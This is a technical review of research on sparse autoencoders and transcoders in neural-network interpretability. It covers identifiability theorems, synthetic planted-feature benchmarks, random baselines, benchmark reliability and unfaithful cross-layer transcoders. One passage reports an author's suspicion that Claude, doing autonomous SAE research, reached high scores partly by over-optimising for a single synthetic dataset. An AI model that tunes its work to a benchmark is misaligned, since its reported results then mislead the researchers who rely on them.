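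For example, suppose z₁ and z₂ each have mean 1 and variance 1. A neuron that carries only z₁ has an energy of 1 + 1² = 2. A neuron that carries (z₁ + z₂)/√2 has the same variance but a mean of 1.41, so its energy is 3. The difference (z₁ − z₂)/√2 has an energy of only 1, but the constraint excludes it because it is sometimes negative. Every permitted mixture has a higher energy than a neuron that carries a single variable.

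To test this, Zhou and Klindt trained encoders on five factors and 100 classes, with either a linear or a non-negative (ReLU) output. The factors were sparse, in the sense just described, in one dataset and hyperspherical (the coordinates of a point on a sphere) in the other. All four combinations of encoder and dataset recovered the factors almost perfectly up to a linear transformation. Only the non-negative encoder trained on sparse data went on to align its neurons with single factors, and it did so slowly. In the other three combinations, the neurons still mixed factors.

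This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because the sparse factors are never negative, whereas coordinates on a sphere can be. A later experiment suggests that this difference in sign matters a lot. Its alignment score pairs each neuron with a factor and averages the strength of their correlations, so a perfect match scores 1. The reference setup scored 0.994. Flipping each factor's sign with probability 0.1 reduced the score to 0.770, and doing so with probability 0.5 reduced it to 0.049. Flipping signs leaves the factors exactly as sparse, so sparsity alone does not produce the alignment.

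Other departures from the theorem's assumptions lowered the score less. It was 0.968 with moderately dependent factors, and 0.984 and 0.990 with two other skewed distributions, though a third lowered it to 0.668. Even a linear output reached 0.968 with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Within a million updates, all ten ReLU runs passed 0.90 with the strongest weight decay, but only three of ten did without it. The theorem describes the optimum, which ordinary training may take a long time to reach.

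**More factors than neurons.** In the last theorem, the label depends on the factors z only through a smaller set of measurements, A\*z. If at most k factors are active at once and the spark of A\* is greater than 2k, the network's encoding matrix A has the same spark. The activations then determine all the factors, even with fewer neurons than factors and each neuron mixing several of them. Zhou and Klindt suggest this explains why SAEs work.

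The uniqueness of the sparse code explains only part of this, because the code is unique for a given A, and someone who fits an SAE has to learn the dictionary too. In their simulation, with 16 factors and 8 neurons, a sparse solver that was given A recovered the factors almost perfectly with one, two or three active at a time, while a linear decoder recovered about half of their variance. Dictionary learning, which had only the activations, reached a matching score of about 0.86 with one active factor and did notably worse with two or three.

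The theorem also requires at least n′ neurons. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks had too few, since they had to reproduce five sparse features from two dimensions. The negative theorem does not cover strictly sparse factors, because its proof needs factors that fill a region of space, and vectors with only a few nonzero entries do not. So neither theorem applies when the factors are sparse, all of them matter to the task, and the layer has fewer than n′ neurons.

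Zhou and Klindt also looked for signs of recovery in real systems. If neurons in different networks capture the same factors, the most interpretable neurons in one network should have close counterparts in the others. In all twelve directed comparisons among four image networks, a neuron's automatic interpretability score correlated positively with the closeness of its best match in the other network. The pattern was weaker in three language models. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations were 0.158 and 0.135, neither statistically significant. Shared factors would produce this pattern, but so might similar training data or architectures.

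### Guarantees and limits for sparse autoencoders

Several groups have studied the SAE directly, assuming that activations are sparse sums of features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, solve a simplified SAE exactly. It has no bias or L1 penalty and uses the same matrix as encoder and decoder. When interfering features form opposed pairs or regular polygons, as they did in the toy networks, the true feature directions are an optimal solution, although the latents can still have the wrong values.

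In one of their examples, feature 1 has its own neuron, and features 2 and 3 are the positive and negative directions of a second neuron. Feature strengths of (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) produce latents of (0.5, 0.2, 0). Feature 2, the strongest, now appears weaker than feature 1, and feature 3 has a latent of 0. No decoder could fix this, because the activations would be the same if feature 2 had a strength of 0.2 and feature 3 were absent.

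Their other example uses three features 120 degrees apart. Given strengths of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0). The layer has again lost information, because strengths of (0.4, 0.2, 0) produce the same activations. But the SAE also misses (0.4, 0.2, 0), the sparsest non-negative code that fits those activations, because its encoder makes a single pass and does not search for the best code.

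These errors disappear only in the limit where the probability that any given feature is active approaches zero. Almost every input with any active features then has just one, and Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE recovers the features exactly. If the SAE has as many latents as there are features, this solution is also unique. Real dictionaries are sparse in a weaker sense. In Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, a typical latent was active very rarely, but an average token could still activate many latents at once.

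Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a more encouraging result. They allow several features at once and ask for less, since they want the features' directions and not their exact strengths. The directions are identifiable under these conditions:

- Each activation vector contains at most a fixed number of features.
- A feature that is present has a substantial strength on average.
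- No feature accompanies another too often. The share of one feature's appearances in which a given other feature also appears must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.
- The directions are nearly at right angles to each other.

A dictionary may still split one feature into several entries. Chen and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained with a simplified version of their method will find every feature with high probability, if the features have random directions and are about equally common. They believe this is the first such proof for any SAE training algorithm.

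The conditions are severe when n, the number of features, is large. With a million features, whenever one feature appears, any given other feature must appear with it less than one time in a thousand. The theorem on training also requires the number of latents to grow at least as fast as n to the power 1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, which means about a billion latents for a million features. Far fewer were enough in the paper's simulations. The proof treats the latents as if they learned independently, but in practice, once one latent has learned a feature, the others are less likely to learn it.

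Concepts that form a hierarchy violate the co-occurrence condition. For example, every picture of a border collie is also a picture of a dog. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) use this example in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* to illustrate feature absorption, in which one latent responds to border collies and the "dog" latent responds to every breed except border collies. They prove that an SAE can produce such patterns when concepts form a hierarchy.

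Absorption can even lower the L1 penalty. Suppose "dog" and "border collie" have directions of length 1 at right angles, and the activations for a picture of a collie contain both at strength 1. The true code has a penalty of 2. A single latent with a direction of length 1 halfway between the two reproduces the activations with a penalty of 1.41. The true and rotated codes for factors that are always on compare in the same way.

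Tang and colleagues also show that when an SAE has more latents than there are true features, many solutions have zero reconstruction error, and some of them contain none of the true features. For example, suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE has three latents with directions (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first and second latents together reproduce the first feature, and the first and third reproduce the second. The error is zero, although every latent is at least 45 degrees from both features. An L1 penalty would rule out this solution, because its activations sum to 1.41 for each feature, compared with 1 for the true solution, but a limit of two active latents would allow it.

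Training can also settle on a suboptimal solution. In Tang and colleagues' smallest case, which has two features, one latent responds to both and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while a second latent never activates. The total error is 1, though 0 is possible. Adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder does not reduce the error as long as the same latent responds to both features. They prove that such spurious minima exist for a wide class of arrangements in which latents combine several features. The proof does not show how often training ends up in one.

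### What could be checked in a language model

The most basic assumption is that sparse factors generated the data, and nobody can check it from activations alone. Zhou and Klindt call it "perhaps a philosophical question that no amount of data or theory will settle". An SAE's sparse codes don't confirm the assumption, because the researcher sets how sparse they are.

Their theorems also apply only to the layer that feeds the linear readout. In a language model that is the last layer, but researchers often fit SAEs to middle layers, as Templeton and colleagues did. No one knows how many independent combinations of factors the next word depends on, so we also can't tell whether the last layer is wide enough for linear recovery.

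Co-occurrence is easier to examine. A researcher could label a sample of texts for a set of concepts and count how often each pair appears together. The counts could show that the condition fails, and certainly would for hierarchical concepts. Even if they showed no failure, the condition might not hold for all of a model's features, because most of them would be missing from the set.

It is also possible to examine the learned dictionary. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, start from a standard condition called restricted isometry, which requires that a dictionary D nearly preserve the length of every code z with at most k nonzero entries:

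(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ. If it holds for codes with up to 2k nonzero entries and δ is below 1, then two different codes with k entries can't produce the same activations, so the spark condition holds too. Checking it directly is hopeless. A dictionary of 4,096 entries with 40 active at a time, the size they used, has about 10⁹⁶ possible sets of active entries. They therefore require the condition only for combinations of entries that arise from pairs of real inputs, and they estimate from samples how far the dictionary departs from it. The estimate is an average, while the condition limits the worst case, so a good value is encouraging but not a proof.

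Under this relaxed condition, Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs fitted to the same data will have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, if both reconstruct the activations well and their codes are varied enough. They also show that, for some dictionaries, a different encoder can reconstruct the activations equally well while activating different entries, so matching dictionaries alone would not guarantee matching codes.

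We can test this prediction by fitting an SAE several times. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, Nelson and colleagues compared runs of a standard SAE that keeps the 40 largest entries. After matching, the dictionary entries from two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means identical directions. The active entries overlapped much less, with only 40% of those active in either run active in both. Letting entries take negative values raised the overlap to 63%. A penalty for violating the relaxed condition then reduced the measured violation from 0.183 to 0.114, but the overlap fell to 53%. However, when a separate search algorithm computed the codes from the same dictionaries, the penalty raised the overlap from 40% to 47%.

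If a theorem guarantees a unique optimum and training reaches it, repeated runs must agree. The runs on Pythia-160M disagree, so either the theorem's assumptions don't hold there or training doesn't reach the optimum, and we can't tell which from the runs. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because an SAE fitted to the records of the room with the lamp and the door could return the two levers on every run, whether or not the room has any levers.

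## Tests on data with planted features

The repeated runs on Pythia-160M were hard to interpret because nobody knows that model's true features. Researchers can avoid this problem by using synthetic activations. They choose a set of feature directions, decide how often and how strongly each feature appears, and add up the features that are present to get each activation vector. They then fit an SAE on the vectors alone and check how many of the planted features its dictionary contains.

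A common score for this check is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which, despite its name, is an average of cosine similarities. Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the planted directions and w₁, w₂ and so on the dictionary's, all of length 1. An algorithm pairs them off, using each direction at most once, so that the total similarity is as large as possible. Then

MCC = average of |wⱼ · dᵢ| over all pairs

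A score of 1 means every pair matches exactly, apart from sign. Some studies skip the pairing and compare each feature with its nearest latent, which is more lenient. Suppose the planted features are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the latents are (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Both features have the same nearest latent, so the lenient score is 0.71. One-to-one matching pairs one of the features with the second latent, which has no overlap with it, so the score falls to 0.35.

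Both scores are above zero even for random directions. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions to a given feature typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it.

### Features of equal and unequal frequency

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features present at once. Any 100 of these directions are almost certainly linearly independent (a spark of 101), so someone who knew the directions could find a unique code for up to 50 active features. The SAEs also had the right number of latents and the right average L0. No one knows either value for a language model.

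The researchers compared four types of SAE. TopK keeps the 20 largest latents for every input. BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 across a batch, so one input may use 30 and another 10. JumpReLU sets each latent to zero when it falls below a learned threshold for that latent. Matryoshka trains nested portions of the dictionary, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own.

In the easier setting, every feature appeared in 0.625% of the inputs. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to its strict limit on active latents for every input, which leaves less room for alternative representations.

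A rough calculation shows how an SAE can explain so much variance without recovering the features. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.34 to an activation vector accounts for 0.34², or about 12%, of its squared length. If each of 20 latents removed 12% of what remained, only 8% would be left. A random dictionary of this size could therefore explain most of the variance if the right latents were found for each activation. An SAE's encoder does not choose latents that well, but explaining 67% of the variance is still weak evidence that the dictionary is correct.

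In the harder setting, some features were far more common than others. Their probabilities of appearing ranged from about three in a million to 6%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with an average of 20 features present at once. Korznikov and colleagues chose this distribution because the latents of SAEs fitted to real models have a similar long tail. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances, and the most common 43% for almost 99%, so an SAE that misses the rest loses little reconstruction accuracy.

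Real activations can inflate explained variance in another way. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that in some models up to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction. An SAE can then explain 99.96% of the total variance while missing a third of the variance outside that direction.

None of those four SAEs used the L1 penalty. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested ReLU SAEs that did, on 256 features in 64 dimensions, with an average of about four to eight present at once. In some versions, the features came in nested pairs, like "dog" and "border collie", which theory predicts an SAE will merge. Across 200 fits, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered all the features, and none merged a pair. The median feature had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.7 with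 its nearest latent. Chance would give about 0.34, and Plascencia required 0.95 for a match. The share of latents active was 10 to 28 times the share of features present.

Doubling the training time made almost no difference, and another 3,300 fits with a more common training procedure also produced no full recovery. The dictionaries improved as λ rose to 0.003. At 0.01, the highest value tested, they got worse, and the activations became weaker but more numerous. These failures don't contradict the recovery theorems, because training may not have reached the best solution.

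### Random baselines on real models

Nobody can count recovered features in a real language model, so researchers use indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether those scores would fall if part of the SAE were random. They fitted SAEs to two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared them with three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random dictionary throughout training. Only the encoder can learn, which determines when each latent is active.
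- The frozen encoder keeps random directions for detecting inputs. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the dictionary.
- The soft-frozen decoder can change its dictionary, but each entry must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

One of the scores, sparse probing, uses the latent that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it. It measures how accurately a classifier can detect the concept from that latent alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The causal editing score measures whether changing latents changes one fact without changing others. For example, a researcher copies latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks that the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its residents speak French.

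These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, because they take the best baseline for each score and no single baseline does well on all of them. In their own significance tests, with three runs per condition, the fully trained SAE does better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Still, a random dictionary scores only 0.03 lower on sparse probing. Among 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

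They also scored how interpretable the latents were. One language model described each latent from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 70%. This makes sense because the encoder determines which texts activate a latent. Freezing the dictionary leaves the encoder free to learn, so a high interpretability score is weak evidence that the dictionary's directions are right.

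The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A dictionary entry that starts at right angles to a feature can turn 37 degrees towards it before reaching the limit of 0.8 cosine similarity with its starting direction, and its similarity to the feature is then 0.6. A stricter version with a limit of 0.95 allows a similarity to the feature of only about 0.31 from the same start. This version explained 69% of the variance but still scored 0.64 on sparse probing and 0.68 on causal editing, so these scores depend only weakly on finding the exact directions.

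Restricted versions of TopK did well on Gemma too. This comparison can't support Korznikov and colleagues' inference that TopK succeeded with planted features only because the setting was simple. If the scores barely distinguish a learned dictionary from a random one, we can't use them to judge whether TopK found Gemma's features. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

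### Hierarchies and correlations

The features in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments were independent, but many real concepts are not. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at once. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, much as golden retriever falls under dog, and dog under animal. A feature in a tree can appear only when its parent does, and two children of the same parent never appear together. The data also include weaker correlations between features, and some features appear much more often than others.

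Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. Besides the MCC, they measured how well each latent detects the feature it matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's activations in which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances in which the latent is active. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is 1 only if both are 1.

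Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 score of about 0.88. Logistic regression, a simple classifier trained with the correct labels, reached 0.974 on the most common 4,096 features. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect these features more accurately than any of the SAEs did.

A follow-up post, *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, reports an MCC of 0.78 for the best SAE. Some of the shortfall comes from the small dictionary, since a dictionary of the same size trained directly on the true feature strengths reached only about 0.87, according to the discussion under the post. Claude, Anthropic's language model, searched for better SAE designs largely on its own, and the post's author suspects that many of the resulting high scores come from over-optimising for this one synthetic dataset.

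A better encoder did not solve the problem in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests. An ordinary SAE computes its code in a single pass, while a Matching Pursuit SAE chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance of any type tested, but had poor MCC and F1 scores. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the other types explained less variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained even more, but their MCC and F1 scores fell. The extra overlap between features gave the search more ways to reconstruct the activations from the wrong latents.

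Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on this benchmark too. TopK again had the best match. Its average nearest-latent similarity was 0.64 with 20 active latents and 0.83 with 100. The others ranged from 0.31 to 0.50, although they explained 77% to 89% of the variance.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat their benchmark as a minimum requirement. The planted features are directions by construction, so an SAE that can't recover them probably can't recover a language model's features either. Success would be weaker evidence than failure, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate, or whether they are all single directions.

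### Do benchmark scores track recovery?

Data with planted features can also be used to test the indirect scores themselves. Chanin (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026) built synthetic versions of three scores from SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests, and applied them to 35 SAEs fitted to the SynthSAEBench data. One of the scores was sparse probing, with classifiers that used 1, 4 or 16 latents.

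The other two scores depend on ablation. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with classifiers for several related concepts. It ablates the latents that matter most to one classifier and measures whether the others stay accurate. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on examples where two concepts always occur together, such as a profession and a gender. It then ablates the latents for the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears.

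This table gives the rank correlation between each score and the MCC, for features common enough that the SAEs should have learned them. A correlation of 1 means the score and the MCC rank the SAEs identically, and −1 means the rankings are reversed.

| Score | Fewest latents | Intermediate | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16 latents used) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500 latents ablated) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
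| SCR (10, 100, 500 latents ablated) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing scores track recovery fairly well. TPP scores at the usual setting of ten latents are unrelated to the MCC, and SCR scores are higher for worse dictionaries when many latents are ablated. Chanin also built a perfect SAE, whose dictionary contained the planted directions and whose encoder returned the true strengths. Even with SCR's usual ten latents, this SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When Chanin ablated 500 latents, TPP and SCR scores also fell during training on Gemma-2-2B, as if training made the SAEs worse.

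Sparse probing tracks recovery here but barely distinguished a random dictionary from a learned one on Gemma, partly because its scores are noisy. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 between the two dictionaries. Chanin estimates, from repeated evaluations of one SAE on the same Gemma layer, that two single-run scores must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The score can also approach its maximum while recovery is still incomplete. In the synthetic test, probes using 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy for nearly every SAE, although the SAEs' MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

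Chanin could not check the interpretability or causal editing scores this way, because the first requires real text and the second requires a real language model. We therefore don't know how well either score tracks recovery.

### When the output is right and the mechanism is wrong

Transcoders are similar to SAEs, but they describe what a layer does rather than what its activations contain. A transcoder takes the layer's input and predicts its output through a few active latents, and researchers use it as a sparse stand-in for the layer when tracing circuits. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) points out that a transcoder can predict the right outputs by a different method from the network's.

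Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each input coordinate as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder normally finds these two parts for each coordinate. Olah then repeated one input in the data, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed a latent for that input, although the layer has no special mechanism for it. Memorising the input lowers the sparsity penalty because it requires only one active latent, while the correct description requires three. Repeating the input in 5% of the data was enough to cause this.

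Olah removed the memorised latent by adding a penalty for differences between how the layer's and the transcoder's outputs respond to small changes in the input. The memorised latent incurs this penalty because it makes the first output depend on all three inputs, while in the layer that output depends only on the first input. The penalty left some other latents slightly wrong, and Olah describes the work as very preliminary. Still, the result shows that comparing responses to input changes can rule out a mechanism even when it is sparse and produces correct outputs.

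The risk is greater when one latent can replace several layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that reads the input to one layer can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and all later ones. Anthropic researchers proposed this design because the same feature often appears in several consecutive layers, and a single latent can then represent it once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests the design on a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. Its four inputs are each 1 or −1, and it checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer computes

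e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1 and f = 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The sum e + f + g + h therefore counts how many of the two pairs have unequal values, and i is 1 only when both do. The second layer depends on the first because it combines the results of the first layer's comparisons.

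The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly using only eight latents, all in the first layer, as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and set the outputs of both layers directly. The other four detected cases where a pair matched. Someone reading this transcoder would conclude that the inputs determine i in one step. In the real network, i depends on e, f, g and h, and cutting that connection breaks the computation. Transcoders trained separately for each layer also reproduced the outputs perfectly, and the one for the second layer did use the intermediate values.

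The shortcut arises because the sparsity term penalizes active latents but adds little or no penalty for the number of layers each one affects. When the number of active latents is limited, an active latent can contribute to every later layer with no added penalty. Other designs multiply each activation by the length of the latent's combined output vector. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers then has a penalty of √2, or about 1.41, while two separate latents have a total penalty of 2. With N layers, the penalties are √N and N. For the same reason, one latent for "dog" and "border collie" had a lower penalty than two.

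The toy model doesn't prove that the shortcut is always the sparsest solution. When the answer is true, three of the network's neurons are active, and the transcoder replaced them with one latent. For the other 12 inputs, the transcoder used two or three latents, even though at most one of the network's neurons is active. In their fuller write-up, the researchers suggest penalizing each layer's output vector separately, which would remove the √N discount. They had not tested this, but a reader who tried it on the language model Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active latents were distributed across layers, so the discount may not be the main cause in real models.

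There is some evidence of the same problem in language models. On GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders, which are trained to predict each layer separately, showed no such imbalance. The researchers also studied how Gemma-2-2B completes a memorised software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which also worked on an invented licence, but the researchers found no counterpart in the cross-layer version. They accept that the cross-layer account could still be correct, because nobody knows how Gemma produces the word. A lookup table is also much easier to build for 16 inputs than for ordinary text.

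In all of these experiments, the SAE or transcoder was trained on fixed data or a fixed network. They show which descriptions a sparsity objective favours, but not what a network would do if it were itself trained with the same objective. Such a network might move its features further apart or represent fewer of them, which would make recovery easier. It might also solve a task like the Boolean one with a lookup table, in which case the one-step description would be correct for that network.

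## Experiments that add a sparse penalty to activations

In the most direct experiment on training a network under an SAE's own objective, researchers added the losses of several SAEs to the loss of a small language model, a method they call SAE regularization. (Regularization is any addition to training that favours some solutions over others, usually simpler ones.)

### Training a language model together with its SAEs

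The language model was a miniature of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It had four layers, each of which passed 64 numbers to the next, and it learned to predict the next character in a collection of Shakespeare's writing. The researchers put an SAE before the first layer and after every layer, which makes five positions, and trained everything together to minimize

C + (1/L) Σᵢ (λᵢRᵢ/‖Xᵢ‖ + Sᵢ)

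C is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next character. Rᵢ is the reconstruction error of the i-th SAE, Sᵢ is its sparsity penalty, λᵢ is its coefficient, and L is the number of layers. Rᵢ and Sᵢ depend on both the SAE and the model, so training lowers them partly by improving the SAE and partly by changing the model's activations so that a few latents can reconstruct them. The researchers aimed for about ten active latents at each position.

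The remaining quantity, ‖Xᵢ‖, is the length of the model's activation vector. Without it, the model could lower the reconstruction error just by shrinking all its activations. Dividing by the length weakens this effect but may not remove it. If Rᵢ is a squared error, halving the activations cuts Rᵢ to a quarter and Rᵢ/‖Xᵢ‖ only to a half, and it also lowers an L1 penalty. Such shrinking shouldn't distort the results much, because the researchers judged the SAEs by how many latents were active and how much worse the model's predictions became, and neither depends directly on scale.

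After training, the researchers discarded the SAEs and fitted new ones to the finished model. A reader asked whether this was because an SAE trained alongside a model will seem more interpretable than it is. One researcher answered that the original SAEs were quite good, but that fitting new ones was the only way to show that the model's own weights had changed.

To score an SAE, they replaced the model's activations at one position with the SAE's reconstruction and recorded how much the cross-entropy loss rose. They varied the SAEs' settings and averaged over ten independently trained pairs of models and SAEs. At an L0 of about 50, the loss rose less in the regularized models at every position. The improvement was reliable at most positions but not after the third layer, where regularization occasionally made the SAE worse. The loss also rose less in the regularized models when reconstructions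 replaced the activations at all five positions at once, which lets the errors build up.

The penalty did not reduce capability here. After the same number of training steps, the regularized models had slightly lower cross-entropy loss than the unregularized ones.

### What the better fit shows

Since new SAEs also fitted better, the models themselves must have changed. It's less clear that they became easier to understand. Each activation vector has only 64 entries, so it is already an exact sum of 64 fixed directions, one per neuron. A description with 50 active latents is hardly shorter, and with 64 neurons the spark condition can guarantee a unique code only up to 32 active latents. The researchers aimed for ten in training, which is within that limit, so a better fit with ten would be stronger evidence that the models became easier to understand.

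Overfitting is another problem. The Shakespeare text is small, the models read it many times, and the researchers think the SAE terms may have lowered the loss by discouraging memorization. If so, the better SAE fit might have the same cause. A model that has memorized particular passages may contain many one-off details that a dictionary can't capture, and anything that reduced memorization would then help the SAE, including a standard penalty on large weights. The experiment didn't compare the SAE terms with such a penalty. With enough data to prevent overfitting, the SAE terms would compete with prediction, and the researchers acknowledge that large coefficients harm the model. They chose coefficients to make the effect easy to see and didn't test small ones. Although the models trained for the same number of steps, the method takes more computation because it also trains the SAEs.

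The researchers themselves raise a more basic objection, that their scores could improve while the model became harder to interpret if each latent combined several features. They say they saw no evidence of this in the latents they worked with, but they didn't measure it.

A latent that combines two features is an SAE error if the model is frozen, but it may be accurate if the model trains with the SAE. Suppose the model has one direction for "a king is speaking" and another for "this line is verse", at right angles, and both features are usually present together with strength 1. Using a separate latent for each feature then gives an L1 penalty of 2. The model could lower this to 1 by storing the combination as a single direction of length 1, and it would lose information only on lines where one feature appears without the other. A new SAE trained on this model would find the combined direction,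 reconstruct the activations perfectly, and describe the model correctly.

So fitting new SAEs helps when the old dictionary misdescribes the model, but it doesn't reveal whether the model no longer represents a distinction. To check for that, we could train simple classifiers to detect each feature from the activations of the regularized model and of an ordinary one. If the classifiers did worse on the regularized model, some of the better fit would have come from the model representing less information.

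### Adapting a model to a finished SAE

The 2025 method that adjusts a trained model to suit a finished SAE uses low-rank adaptation, which changes a large model by training relatively few numbers. It keeps each weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, then training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The researchers trained only A and B, with the SAE in place.

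Adapting the model cut the rise in loss from inserting the SAE by 30 to 55%. For example, if an SAE raised a model's loss from 2.00 to 2.20, adaptation would lower it to between 2.09 and 2.14. The remaining increase is the capability lost when the adapted model runs with the SAE in place.

This did not make the SAE describe the original model more accurately, because it reconstructs that model's activations exactly as well as before.

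The model could adapt to the SAE by rescaling a feature it already uses or by switching to a different variable. Suppose the SAE returns 0.8 whenever a feature has strength 1, a typical effect of an L1 penalty. The later layers can multiply by 1.25 and keep using the same feature. Now suppose the dictionary has no entry for quoted speech. The later layers can rely on the latent for quotation marks instead, which fails when dialogue is written without them. Both changes close some of the gap, so we can't tell from its size whether the adapted model uses the same variables as the original.

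Whether this matters depends on which model we want to understand. If the adapted model runs with the SAE in place, its later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction at that point, so the latents are the variables that pass through it. But we learn very little from the adaptation about what the original model was doing.

### An activation function that favours single neurons

Interpretability researchers were changing language models to make them easier to read before SAEs became the usual tool. Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The neurons in the feed-forward layers are often polysemantic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to reduce this with a new activation function, the softmax linear unit or SoLU:

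SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns the layer's inputs into positive shares that add up to 1, with much bigger shares for bigger inputs. SoLU then multiplies each input by its share. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a feature with its own neuron passes almost unchanged. An input of (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so a feature spread over many neurons shrinks sharply. SoLU adds nothing to the loss, but it pushes the network toward sparse activations, much as a sparsity penalty does.

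With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. The researchers then added a normalization step after SoLU, which subtracts the layer's mean from every activation and divides by the standard deviation. With this step, SoLU models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

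Some of the researchers rated the interpretability of 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages on which it was most active, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but no SoLU scored about halfway between the two, so SoLU wasn't responsible for the whole improvement.

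The normalization step also let the network get around SoLU. Suppose a feature produces the input (1, −1, 1, −1). SoLU shrinks this to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), compared with 3.8 for the feature with its own neuron. The single-neuron feature's vector is then six times as long as the other. Normalization turns the shorter vector back into (1, −1, 1, −1) and makes the two equally long, so the next layer receives both at full strength.

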